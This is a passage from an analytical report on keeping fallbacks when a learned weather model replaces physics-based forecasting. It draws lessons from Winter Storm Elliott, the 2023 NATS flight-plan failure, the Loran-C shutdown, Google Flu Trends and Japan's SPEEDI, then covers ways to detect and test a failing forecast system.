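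Texas kept the power on despite the poor forecast. Woodfin (2023), in *Review of Winter Storm Elliott*, credits the performance of the state's power stations and "conservative operations", the practice of keeping extra capacity available. Spare generation can make up for a poor forecast if there is enough of it and it keeps working in the cold.

### What else can cover the shortfall

The simplest correction is for staff to add a margin to the forecast by hand, which takes no new software. Santee Cooper and LG&E/KU, the two eastern operators with the smallest errors for 24 December, had both done this. With only two operators, it is hard to say how much the margin helped. If operators added a margin before every cold spell, they would often pay for power that nobody uses.

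Buying power from neighbours worked less well, since a neighbour is a useful fallback mainly if it is far enough away to have different weather. On the morning of 24 December, six operators were at the highest emergency level at once, according to FERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023). PJM had been sending emergency power to its neighbours but had to cut those exports as its own plants failed. But the Southern Company, which serves part of the Southeast, got 1,000 MW from Florida, where the cold was less severe.

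Operators can also pay customers to use less electricity. In PJM, the companies that organise these reductions said they could cut 7,400 MW on 24 December but delivered only 2,400 MW, according to Utility Dive, which would have left an operator relying on the promised figure 5,000 MW short.

The last resort is load shedding, in which the operator orders local utilities to disconnect some customers, usually in rotation. Operators in the Southeast cut more than 5,400 MW in all. TVA's cuts lasted nearly eight hours in total and reached 3,000 MW. Duke Energy Carolinas ordered power restored at 10 a.m. on 24 December, but its staff were still reconnecting the last circuits by hand at 3:45 p.m.

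Operators can shed load without relying on a forecast because they can see a shortage directly. The grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 cycles per second when demand exceeds supply. Early on 24 December, it dropped to 59.936, just below the level at which operators must respond. A flood agency has no equally quick way to check a forecast of rain four days away.

Cutting power can also cause new failures. None of the ten gas producers that answered FERC and NERC's questions had registered its facilities as critical users of electricity. A utility could therefore cut power to a gas field that supplies the power stations it is trying to keep running.

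### Planning for several errors at once

FERC and NERC recommended that operators consider assessing risks several days before severe cold, allowing for demand forecast errors, fuel shortages, frozen plants and simultaneous problems on neighbouring grids. They also suggested calling on power stations early and paying their owners for fuel and other costs even if the stations are never used. Without that payment, owners have little reason to buy expensive gas for a storm that may turn out mild.

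The Southwest Power Pool's (SPP) Uncertainty Response Team sorts past errors in demand forecasts, wind forecasts and generator availability by the weather in which they occurred. It then estimates the likely errors for each hour of the next seven days, including the chance of all three kinds of error occurring together. Staff see a middling scenario, a bad one and a very bad one. Before Winter Storm Elliott, SPP called on several thousand megawatts of mostly gas-fired generation, partly to give the plants time to secure fuel.

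This is a better way to set reserves than using a bell curve for demand alone. SPP still had a 9% forecast error, and twice on 23 December it ran so low on reserves that it reduced exports to its neighbours, but it avoided system-wide load shedding. Its estimates come from past errors, so they may be too small for a storm unlike any in the record.

These descriptions of SPP and ERCOT date from 2023. Both operators had several suppliers then, but the suppliers may all have relied on the same kind of evidence. MISO described the whole industry's practice as "heavily dependent on historical data".

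### The 2020 lockdowns

Winter Storm Elliott lasted a few days, but the lockdowns of 2020 changed the pattern of demand for weeks as governments closed offices, shops and factories. Researchers call this a *distribution shift*, a change in conditions that makes new cases differ from those a model was fitted to. Temperature and calendar data gave existing models no sign that a Tuesday in April now had few commuters.

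Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, found that models fitted to past data performed poorly from the start of the pandemic. They started with a *generalised additive model*, which adds together separate curves for influences such as temperature and time of day, and used a *Kalman filter* to adjust it each time new consumption data arrived. The filter makes larger corrections when the new data is estimated to be more reliable than the old model. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down earlier, to anticipate what would happen in France. The adaptive methods reduced errors significantly compared with traditional models.

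A simplified example shows how quickly such a method can recover. Suppose demand falls suddenly from 60,000 to 51,000 MW, and each day the model corrects 30% of its remaining error. The error starts at 9,000 MW and after n days is:

9,000 × 0.7ⁿ

After a week, the error is about 740 MW, or 1.5% of the new demand. The same rule would help little in a two-day storm. If the first day's forecast was 9,000 MW too low, the second day's would still be 6,300 MW too low. On the first normal day afterwards, the forecast would be about 4,600 MW too high, because the model would have partly adjusted to the storm.

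In practice, the second day's forecast would be worse. PJM made its forecast for the morning of 24 December before the evening peak of the 23rd, so its model couldn't yet have learned from that peak. An adaptive model works well for a lasting change, but an operator still needs a manual override for a short one.

### Data centres

Large data centres are also changing demand. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) says that computing sites, including those for AI and cryptocurrency, present "unique challenges" for forecasting and planning. In ERCOT's region, large loads in operation totalled 5,728 MW by February 2026, according to slides from NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). That is nearly 8% of the region's record winter peak in 2022.

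Chernyakhovskiy (2026), of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, separates two uncertainties about data centres. The first is whether companies will build them, which matters when deciding whether to build new power stations. If every request to connect to ERCOT's grid led to a finished site, peak demand there would quadruple by 2032, which is very unlikely. The second is how much electricity each finished site will use, which depends on how busy and how efficient it is. This uncertainty matters more for forecasting the next day's demand.

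Averaging helps a forecaster less with data centres than with homes, because there are far fewer of them. If each varies by 50% around its usual demand, independently of the others, the total varies by 0.05% for a million homes and by 16% for ten data centres. Data centres may not vary independently, since one company can own several and move work between them. The usual inputs, temperature and holidays, may explain little of this variation. Grid operators could ask the companies for their hourly schedules, which would help more than adding another vendor's model fitted to the same historical data.

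Data centres can also disconnect from the grid without warning. Many can switch to their own batteries or generators when the voltage dips, and one disturbance can affect several sites at once. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load disconnected within seconds. The grid then has too much power, so ordinary standby plants don't help. Other generators have to reduce their output faster than staff can arrange it. ERCOT has proposed rules that would require large sites to stay connected through brief disturbances.

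Procedures have lagged behind the growth. According to EPRI, an electricity research institute, responses to an earlier NERC alert showed that companies had no specific procedures for large loads in areas such as modelling and near-term planning. In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, and required answers by 3 August. The accompanying guideline on reducing the risks is voluntary, and MRO's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* (2026) describes it as an interim measure while NERC updates its formal standards.

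## What other public services learned from depending on one tool

No weather service has yet switched off its physics-based global model, so nobody knows how a flood agency would cope without one. Four other public services have had comparable trouble. The program that reads flight plans for British air traffic control failed. The United States closed a ground-based backup for satellite navigation. Google's flu estimates went wrong while an older survey was still running, and Japan's radiation forecasts lacked a vital input after the Fukushima accident.

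Only Google's system learned its rules from data, and it was far simpler than a modern learned weather model. The other three cases are not evidence about machine learning, but they show what happens to fallbacks when people need them.

### Air traffic control: one flight plan stops two systems

NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over Britain, needs to know each aircraft's route before it arrives. Airlines file their flight plans with Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic and passes the plans to the countries along the route. At NATS, a program picks out the British part of each route for the controllers. In a typical busy hour it handles 700 to 800 plans.

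NATS had three protections against losing this program. A backup ran in a separate room with its own power supply and data feed. Another system stored the next four hours of flight data. Staff could also enter flight plans by hand, as they mostly had until NATS automated the work in 2004.

At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, later appointed an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened after the plan arrived.

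The program found where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then searched the airline's original plan for the point where it would leave. That point was missing because Eurocontrol had added it afterwards, and the next point along the route was missing too. The program then searched for Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL, and found DVL in the plan. But that entry was for Devils Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code and which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached Britain.

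The flight now seemed to leave Britain before it arrived. The program couldn't process this, so it shut down, as designed, to avoid sending controllers false data. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. NATS (2023) reported that the program had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without losing both systems.

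The backup's separate room and power supply made no difference, because identical software fails on identical inputs. NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware faults. The supplier agreed that, with hindsight, the design should not have passed the second system a flight plan that had already stopped the first.

### Six hours to restart

Restarting the program didn't help either. The system that delivered the flight plans kept each one in a queue until the program confirmed that it had processed the plan. Every time engineers restored the connection, the queue resent the Los Angeles plan and the program shut down again. Computers in the CrowdStrike outage were stuck in a similar loop.

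Engineers had set up a second queue to hold back new plans, and believed that no data was reaching the program. NATS found that this belief led them to rule out a single bad flight plan and look for a more complicated fault. The specialist who could do a full restart was on call at home because of the holiday, and took about an hour and a half to arrive. NATS didn't contact the supplier until more than four hours after the failure. The supplier, which had built both the program and the queue, worked out a solution within about half an hour.

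Meanwhile, staff typed in about 60 flight plans an hour, roughly 8% of the usual rate. NATS's centre at Swanwick had seven terminals, so each plan would have taken about seven minutes if all of them were in use. The centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but its staff weren't trained to enter complete plans. Normally, people only corrected the few plans the program rejected, so NATS had kept just enough staff and equipment for that.

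The four-hour store provided less time than it seemed to. Airlines keep changing routes, heights and departure times, so the stored data became less accurate from the moment the program stopped. Staff had to spend most of their effort on updates for aircraft already in the air. NATS considered a bigger store but concluded that it would mostly hold more out-of-date plans. A weather service that loses its analysis has the same problem, because its last forecast becomes less accurate as time passes.

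NATS therefore had to limit traffic well before the store ran out. It accepted 360 flights an hour across Britain from 11:00 a.m., 60 from 12:30 p.m. and 30 from 1:00 p.m. Staff found 365 flights they could safely exempt from the limits. The program was working again at 2:27 p.m., and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 6:03 p.m.

There were no safety incidents, so in that respect the manual fallback worked. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. The CAA estimates that about 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some passengers didn't get home until the end of the week. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

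### The older software would have coped

In June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, NATS tested the version of the program it had introduced in 2018. That version had the same flaw in its search for the exit point, but also had a separate check that would have caught the nonsensical result. The program would then have sent the plan to a person and carried on processing the others.

The supplier had largely rewritten the software in 2021 to handle a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version left the check out. NATS hadn't known about the check, so it couldn't have noticed the omission.

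This is good evidence that retiring an old system can remove a protection that nobody has listed, but it doesn't show that NATS should have kept the 2018 version as its backup. That version couldn't handle the new airspace without changes, and someone would have had to maintain and test it alongside the new one. NATS told the panel that this kind of cost was the main obstacle to using different software in a backup. It uses different backup software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but knew of no air traffic service that did so for flight plans.

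Keeping old technology for too long also causes trouble. NATS plans to replace the flight plan program and the system it feeds by 2030, after missing an earlier target of 2015. The panel understood that by 2030 the staff who can maintain the old systems will have retired.

### Who pays for a better fallback

The panel asked NATS whether it could expand manual processing. NATS replied that reaching 80% of the program's capacity would take about 200 more staff, on duty around the clock for the busiest seven months, and cost £10.75 million a year. It also expected that so many people typing quickly would make dangerous mistakes. The panel accepted that a full manual backup wasn't justified on either cost or safety grounds.

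On cost alone, the case is closer than that suggests. If the extra staff could have prevented the whole loss of £75 million to £100 million, one such failure every seven to nine years would be enough to justify their cost. But they would prevent only part of the loss, and only in the months they worked, so failures would need to be more frequent than that.

NATS itself has much less reason to spend the money. It expected the failure to bring a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its 2023 performance targets, while the airlines lost about £65 million. A company that compared only its own costs would not hire the 200 people. Similarly, a weather service that considered only its own budget would close a model to save money, even if a flood agency bore most of the risk.

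The panel made 34 recommendations. It asked NATS to review its fallback procedures, software testing and policy on using different software in backups. It also wanted suitably skilled engineers on site at busy times, earlier warnings to airlines, and regular rehearsals involving the whole industry. The CAA hadn't audited the changes to the program, largely because a failure seemed unlikely to endanger anyone. The panel asked the CAA to consider how much traffic a fallback could handle, as well as whether it was safe.

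NATS corrected the software within 21 days. The industry held its first joint rehearsal in February 2025 and plans to repeat it every year, according to the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025). The CAA accepted NATS's evidence on software diversity, but its status report gives no detail about which systems now have different software in their backups.

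NATS fixed the original fault in three weeks, but the recommendation to keep as much airspace open as possible during a failure was one of the last two of the 34 recommendations to close. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) confirmed in June, almost three years after the failure, that all 34 were complete or part of continuing work.

### Satellite navigation: closing the ground-based backup

The Global Positioning System (GPS) gives ships, aircraft and vehicles their position to within a few metres. It also supplies the exact time to mobile networks, power grids and banks, many of whose customers do not know they depend on satellites.

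The United States had an older system, Loran-C, which the Coast Guard ran from ground stations. A receiver measured how much later a radio pulse arrived from one station than from another. Each microsecond of difference meant that one station was about 300 m further away, and this difference in distance placed the ship on a curve on the chart. Another pair of stations gave a second curve, and the ship was where the two crossed. This position was accurate to about a quarter of a nautical mile, or 460 m.

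Loran-C was much less accurate than GPS but hard to disrupt. GPS signals come from satellites about 20,000 km up and arrive extremely weak, so a small transmitter can drown them out. Loran's signals were far stronger and used a different part of the radio spectrum. The two systems also shared no transmitters, which made Loran a more independent backup than NATS's second computer.

The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center warned in *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001) that GPS was open to accidental and deliberate interference. A later expert panel, led by the GPS pioneer Bradford Parkinson, unanimously recommended upgrading Loran-C to a more accurate version called eLoran and keeping it for 20 years. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security said it would do this.

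A year later, a new administration proposed closing Loran-C instead, expecting to save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. The Coast Guard argued that few people still used the system, and it stopped most of the American signals on 8 February 2010. That April, it demolished the 411 m tower at Port Clarence, Alaska. Congress later restricted the dismantling of the remaining sites, but by then much of the network would have been expensive to revive.

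The Coast Guard's point about the number of users was reasonable, because a backup signal doesn't help a ship without a receiver, and most owners had little reason to buy one. Supporters of eLoran were in effect asking the government to pay for a new service and persuade people to use it, which would have cost more than leaving the old transmitters on.

### Timing faults and jamming

On 26 January 2016, a mistake made while the US Air Force was retiring a GPS satellite caused other satellites to broadcast a time correction that was wrong by about 13 microseconds. Positions weren't affected, because receivers calculate them without that correction. But some mobile networks need their clocks to agree within about 1.5 microseconds, and equipment in several countries raised alarms for hours. The fault also disrupted some of the BBC's digital radio broadcasts. Many operators kept their services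 running because they had local atomic clocks that could keep accurate time without GPS.

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, lost its main services for about six days in July 2019 because of a fault on the ground. Most users noticed little, since their receivers could also use GPS. A second satellite system protects well against a fault in the first, but jamming can block both because their signals are weak and share some frequencies.

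In 2012, GPS jamming from North Korea affected more than 1,000 aircraft and about 250 ships over 16 days. More jamming in 2016 sent some South Korean fishing boats back to port. In the spring of 2024, Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for about a month because interference kept disrupting GPS and the airport had no suitable landing procedure that worked without it. Flights resumed once the airport had such a procedure. At most airports, crews could still use ground-based radio aids.

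American aviation has kept some of those aids. The Federal Aviation Administration is closing part of its network of radio beacons, but intends to keep enough for an aircraft without GPS to reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. This is a sensible middle course between keeping the whole network and closing it completely, as the Coast Guard did with Loran-C. The smaller network couldn't support normal traffic, but it was planned for a particular emergency.

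Closing Loran saved $38 million a year, a small enough sum that even a rare GPS failure could outweigh it. The research institute RTI International estimated in 2019 that losing GPS would cost the US economy about $1 billion a day. If a ground-based backup could prevent a tenth of that loss, it would make up for a year's savings in about nine hours without GPS, and it would break even if a 30-day outage happened about once in 80 years. Nobody can estimate the probability of such an outage well, and this rough calculation leaves out the cost of upgrading Loran and buying receivers.

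### Rebuilding what was closed

The US has been slow to build a backup for GPS. In 2018 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set up a ground-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if Congress funded it. The department tested technologies from 11 companies and reported in January 2021 that no single technology met every need. The US still had no national backup system by 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, opened an inquiry into alternatives.

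Britain kept one Loran transmitter, at Anthorn in Cumbria. It can provide the time, but a receiver can't work out its position from that station alone, and Britain's neighbours closed theirs at the end of 2015. In October 2023 the British government promised to develop a proposal for a national eLoran system. The jamming gave South Korea a more immediate reason to act. The country still had Loran-C stations when the jamming began, and started adapting them for eLoran after 2016.

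South Korea's head start shows why keeping old sites can be worthwhile even if the equipment needs replacing. The American experience suggests that a service shouldn't assume it can quickly reverse a closure once the risk becomes obvious. Eight years after the shutdown, Congress was asking for a backup again, and seven years later the country still didn't have one.

### Google Flu Trends: the slower system found the error

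Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already tracked flu through a network of doctors, who report each week how many of their patients have flu-like symptoms. Collecting and publishing those reports took one to two weeks, while Google could produce an estimate within about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They tested 50 million common search terms to see which ones rose and fell with the CDC's figures, and chose 45. They then fitted this formula:

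log(P/(1 − P)) = a + b · log(Q/(1 − Q))

Here P is the share of visits to the doctor that involve flu-like symptoms, and Q is the share of searches that use the chosen terms. Ginsberg and colleagues fitted a and b to past data. On data they had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. The researchers said that Flu Trends wasn't designed to replace traditional surveillance.

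The formula doesn't account for why people are searching. If b is 1 and both shares are small, a 30% increase in flu searches raises the estimate by about 30%, whether people are ill or have just watched a worrying news report.

Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came in spring instead of winter. Google revised the model, which then began to overestimate flu levels. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, it at times predicted more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported.

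They also compared it with a simple forecast based on the CDC's older reports and the time of year. The errors below are in percentage points of all doctor visits.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---:|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC reports | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Flu Trends was faster than the CDC reports, but its error was 56% larger than that of a forecast made from old data. Combining it with the CDC reports still cut the reports' error by about a quarter. Flu Trends usually overestimated for several weeks in a row, so the combined method could correct for this as new CDC figures arrived. Flu Trends was therefore still worth having, provided the CDC's network kept running.

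Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's search engine were partly to blame. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it started offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or a cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if no more people were ill. Engineers improving the search engine may therefore have made the company's flu model less accurate, much as ECMWF's better analysis made AIFS's forecasts worse.

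People could see the error because doctors were still counting patients. Their weekly counts measured the same quantity that Flu Trends estimated, without using search data. A count that arrived two weeks late could still be used to check the estimate for the week it covered. Without these counts, the high Flu Trends figures for the winter of 2012–13 would probably have looked like the result of a bad flu season, and the season was in fact bad to some extent.

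The two sources weren't completely independent. Google had fitted its formula to the CDC's data, and frightening news may lead people to see a doctor as well as search online. But doctors count a case only when the patient has a fever and other symptoms, so the news should affect the CDC's figures much less.

No public service broke down because of Flu Trends. Health officials kept using the CDC's reports. Google began adding CDC data to its model in 2014, then stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 and offered its search data to researchers instead. If the CDC had closed its network after seeing the correlation of 0.97, it would have lost the data needed to discover the problem and fix it.

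### Japan's radiation forecasts without emission data

Japan had spent decades developing SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information. This physics-based model used wind, rain and terrain to calculate where radioactive material from a nuclear plant would go and what dose people would receive. Officials planned to use its maps to decide who should leave.

SPEEDI needed an estimate of how much radioactive material the plant was releasing, which a separate system was meant to calculate from instruments inside the reactors. Fukushima also had 24 fixed monitors around its nuclear plants, which could measure the radiation that reached them.

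The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut power and communications at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, so the forecast never received the emission data it needed. The disaster also disabled 23 of the 24 radiation monitors whose measurements could have replaced the forecast. The two methods differed in almost every way, but both relied on equipment in the same disaster area.

Staff ran SPEEDI anyway, assuming that the plant was releasing one unit of radioactive material an hour. The calculated dose is proportional to the release, so a release 1,000 times larger gives every town 1,000 times the dose. The map therefore shows which towns would be worst affected, but not how badly.

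The timing of the release was a bigger problem. Suppose the wind blows out to sea until 3 p.m. and then turns inland. A release at 2 p.m. would mostly miss the population, but one at 4 p.m. would pass over a town. Even with a perfect wind forecast, officials can't predict which will happen if nobody knows when the reactor will leak.

The government instead ordered evacuations by distance. On the evening of 11 March it told people within 3 km of the plant to leave, and the next day it extended this to 10 km and then 20 km. This was simple and needed no forecast, but some residents of the town of Namie moved north-west to the district of Tsushima, and on 15 March the wind carried a large release in that direction. The village of Iitate, about 40 km from the plant, was also badly contaminated, and the government didn't designate it for evacuation until 22 April.

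The SPEEDI maps didn't reach the prime minister's decision-makers in time to influence the first evacuations, and the public saw none until 23 March. Two official inquiries disagreed about how much this mattered. The government's investigation committee, chaired by Yotaro Hatamura, concluded in 2012 that even maps based on an assumed release could have helped towns choose a better time or direction to leave. The parliamentary commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa considered the forecasts too uncertain to base the first evacuations on.

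Both conclusions are reasonable because they concern different uses of the forecast. A map of the likely wind could have helped the people of Namie avoid going north-west, but it couldn't have shown the government how far the evacuation zone should extend, which was the use officials had originally planned for SPEEDI.

In October 2014 Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority decided not to base evacuation on SPEEDI. Under its guidelines, people within about 5 km of a plant leave when conditions inside the plant reach a defined level of danger, before any major release. People between about 5 and 30 km away first shelter indoors. If measured radiation reaches 500 microsieverts an hour, they evacuate within hours, and if it reaches 20, they move away within about a week.

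The new policy avoids relying on a number that may be unavailable during an accident, but it depends heavily on monitors, and those failed almost completely in 2011. Monitors also detect radiation only after it has arrived, so some people may be exposed before they are told to leave. Some local governments still wanted forecasts, and in 2016 the national government allowed them to use forecasts on their own responsibility.

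### Which fallbacks were independent and in use

The table compares the main alternatives in each case. "Practised" means that people had used the fallback for the job they would need it to do.

| Fallback | Independent of the main tool? | Practised? | Cut or limited to save money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATS's second computer | No, same software | For hardware faults | Different software judged too expensive |
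| NATS's manual entry | Yes, apart from shared data systems | Only for a few plans at a time | Expansion rejected, partly on cost |
| Loran-C for GPS | Yes | By a shrinking number of users | Closed in 2010 |
| The CDC's doctors for Flu Trends | Largely | Every week | No |
| Radiation monitors for SPEEDI | No, the same disaster disabled both | In ordinary conditions | Cost wasn't the main cause |

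The CDC's network did best, and it was the only fallback that staff had kept using at full scale for its normal purpose, so nobody had to switch it on or remember how it worked. This supports keeping a physics-based forecast in daily use instead of storing its code for an emergency. Regular use may not be why the network did best, though, since Flu Trends also presented the easiest problem: its errors developed over months, while NATS had only hours to respond.

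A fallback needs enough capacity and the right equipment as well as independence from the main system. NATS's staff could enter flight plans by hand even when the software failed, but they could handle only 8% of the traffic that way. Loran-C could have worked through a GPS failure, but few people had kept their receivers. Similarly, a physics-based weather model might keep working despite a fault in a learned one, but it would be of little use if flood agencies had removed the software that reads its output.

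These cases can't show how often a learned weather model would fail, because they are well known for going wrong and leave out the services that replaced an old tool without trouble. The failures also took different forms. NATS's program stopped completely, so staff knew at once that they needed the fallback. A learned model that receives bad data may instead go on producing plausible maps, as Flu Trends went on producing plausible flu figures.

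NATS could also reduce demand on its fallback by keeping aircraft on the ground. This made it safe to process 60 flight plans an hour, though it stranded a great many people. Reservoir engineers can't delay the rain, so a fallback for flood forecasting would have to deliver enough of the forecast on time from the start.

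## Designing and testing a fallback

A forecasting system can fail by stopping, as the British flight-plan program did, or by continuing to run but producing wrong forecasts, as Google Flu Trends did. A fallback has to cover both kinds of failure, and the second is much harder to cover.

Operators will notice right away if the learned model stops producing forecasts, and they can use the previous forecast for a while. If the model misses its noon run, the reservoir engineer still has the 6 a.m. forecast, which will be only slightly less accurate. How long the fallback can take depends on who needs it. If a flood is four days away and the engineer needs 36 hours to lower the reservoir, there are 60 hours to switch systems and produce a new forecast. A grid operator who has to choose tomorrow's power stations by early afternoon may have only three hours, so a fallback that takes a day to start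 would be too slow for the operator, though it would work for the engineer.

A wrong forecast arrives on time and looks normal, so staff may never use the fallback, however good it is. They need a *detector*, which is any check that warns them to stop trusting the main system.

### Noticing that a forecast is wrong

Staff can't rely on looking at the maps to spot a bad forecast. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) describes a learned model's one-hour forecasts as visually indistinguishable from the real weather, even to an expert. A neural network could tell the model's forecasts from the real weather, but that doesn't help staff tell bad forecasts from good ones.

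Staff can't simply keep watch either. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this job and that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but learned weather models rarely fail that way.

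The easiest alarm to set up is one based on the spread of the model's own ensemble. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) sorts forecasts into ten groups by spread and compares their errors. For three learned ensembles trained to give probabilities, errors ten days ahead were 8.9 to 14 times as large in the group with the most spread as in the group with the least. Part of that gap comes from geography, because weather varies more over Canada than near the equator, which makes both spread and error larger over Canada on any day. The ratio therefore overstates how well spread separates days with good forecasts from days with bad ones in a single town.

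The members of an ensemble also share their model's faults. If a network has learned to make the Arctic too warm, all its forecasts will be too warm and will agree with one another. A second model might reveal the fault, provided it doesn't have the same one. Suppose the main model makes an error three times its usual size, and an alarm sounds whenever the two models differ by more than they do on 95% of ordinary days. If they are equally accurate and their errors follow a joint bell curve, the chance of an alarm depends on how closely those errors are correlated:

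| Correlation between the two models' errors | Chance that the alarm sounds |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 14% |

The ten learned models that Garg and colleagues compared had an average correlation of about 0.5, so a second learned model might expose only three in ten of these large errors.

*Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes an ECMWF hybrid that works like Canada's, nudging the IFS towards a learned forecast. The paper counts "busts", six-day forecasts whose large-scale pattern had a correlation of less than 40% with what happened. From June 2024 to February 2026, the IFS had 6 busts over Europe, 14 over North America and 12 over East Asia. The hybrid had 3, 9 and 5, and the learned AIFS had slightly fewer still. The hybrid's busts didn't always fall on the same dates as those of the AIFS, even though a close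 relative of the AIFS steers the hybrid. Disagreement between even such similar systems could therefore be a useful alarm, but a count of the shared dates is needed to judge how useful.

Some dangerous situations can be recognised in advance. *Track-Dependent Links between Tropical Cyclones and Extratropical Predictability* (2026) reports a strong link between tropical cyclones and busts in the first week of a forecast. Cyclones can disturb the weather far downstream when they curve out of the tropics, so a service could bring in extra staff and make its alarms more sensitive whenever a storm starts to curve that way.

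### Fresh observations and strange inputs

Nobody can check a forecast of Friday's rain on Monday, but its first few hours are soon open to comparison with thermometers and rain gauges. Suppose a station's forecast errors are typically 2 degrees, and a software change adds a steady error of half a degree. Averaging *n* independent errors shrinks their random part to 2/√n degrees. For the half-degree to be three times as large as the random part:

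3 × 2/√n = 0.5, so n = 144

Checking one station four times a day would take 36 days to reveal the fault. Checking fifty stations that often would reveal it within a day, provided they were far enough apart for their errors to be independent. Such checks would catch a fault like the one ECMWF found when it changed its analysis, but not a fault that appears only in ice storms.

Another approach is to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network usually produces a plausible forecast from such an input anyway. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, built a model that helps detect these inputs. It forecasts by moving random noise step by step towards a temperature map, normally along a fairly direct path. During training they also gave it corrupted inputs, and penalised it unless the path then bent sharply.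 A sharply bent path in live use is therefore a sign that the input is unlike the training data.

The test used six-hour forecasts, with artificial hot spots added to cold regions of the input. The main measure was the chance that a corrupted input would be scored as more suspicious than a normal one, which is 50% for random guessing. The new model reached 99%, compared with 86% for disagreement among three ordinary models and 51% for a standard check of how probable the output was. When the alarm was set to sound for 5% of normal inputs, it missed only 1.6% of the corrupted ones.

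These figures are impressive, but a physically impossible hot spot is easier to recognise than a real, record-breaking heatwave. The 5% false-alarm rate is also a problem, because at four runs a day it means 73 false alarms a year. If only one input a year is actually bad, almost 99% of the alarms will be false and staff will soon ignore them.

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, score the input and the forecast together. They train a second network on past pairs of inputs and outcomes, then use it to estimate the probability *p* of each new pair. Their reasoning, in simplified form, is that:

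log(error) ≤ constant − log p(input, forecast)

An improbable pair can therefore have a larger error. Raonić and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of waves and fluids and in humidity forecasts based on satellite data. In the wave tests it held for four forecasting networks, so a service might be able to use the check on a model it hadn't built. But they call the formula heuristic, and some pairs that look ordinary will still have large errors. Their alarm goes off when a score falls 1.5 standard deviations below the typical score. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would flag about 7% of normal cases, or nearly 100 runs a year.

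A sensible compromise is to alert a duty forecaster when any one detector raises an alarm, but to switch systems automatically only when two different detectors agree. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm together about four times a year. Requiring agreement also means the automatic switch will miss more real failures, leaving the forecaster to deal with them.

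### What each fallback costs and how it decays

The times in this table are rough estimates, and assume that the fallback's inputs are still available.

| Fallback | Time to a usable forecast | What decays |
|---|---|---|
| Old model at full scale | None, since the latest run is ready | Little, while people use it |
| Old model at lower resolution | None, if it runs every day | Local corrections, if nobody refits them |
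| Cold standby | Hours after a recent test, perhaps weeks without one | Code, hardware, calibration and staff skills |
| Another institution's forecast | Minutes, if the data link already works | The link and the local corrections |
| Simple statistical rules | Seconds to minutes | Their fit to present conditions |
| Human forecasters | Minutes to hours | Skill at working without the main model |

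Running the old model at full scale is the safest and most expensive choice. It produces a new forecast for comparison several times a day and keeps staff familiar with the model.

A coarser version can take far less computing. As a rule of thumb, computing rises with the cube of the resolution, so running a 9 km model at 18 km takes about an eighth as much. Cutting the ensemble from 50 members to 10 as well reduces the total to about a fortieth. In an ideal ensemble, having fewer members raises the squared error of the average forecast by only 8%. The coarser grid will make forecasts worse still, especially for rain over mountains, and ten members can express a probability only in steps of 10%. The service still has to run data assimilation, but the learned model needs that anyway.

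A *cold standby* is a system that staff restart only when they need it. Once restarted, it may produce a forecast in the usual time. Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can’t Replace Humans—Yet* (2024) reports that a physics-based run takes two to three hours and a learned one takes minutes. Restarting the system is harder, because a new operating system may break the old code, a satellite feed may change its format, and the only person who understood an error message may have retired.

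Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of a change that stops a cold standby from working. After two years without testing or repair, there is a 52% chance that it won't start. If staff test it once a year and repair any faults, it will be broken about 16% of the time on average. Monthly tests reduce that to 1.5%.

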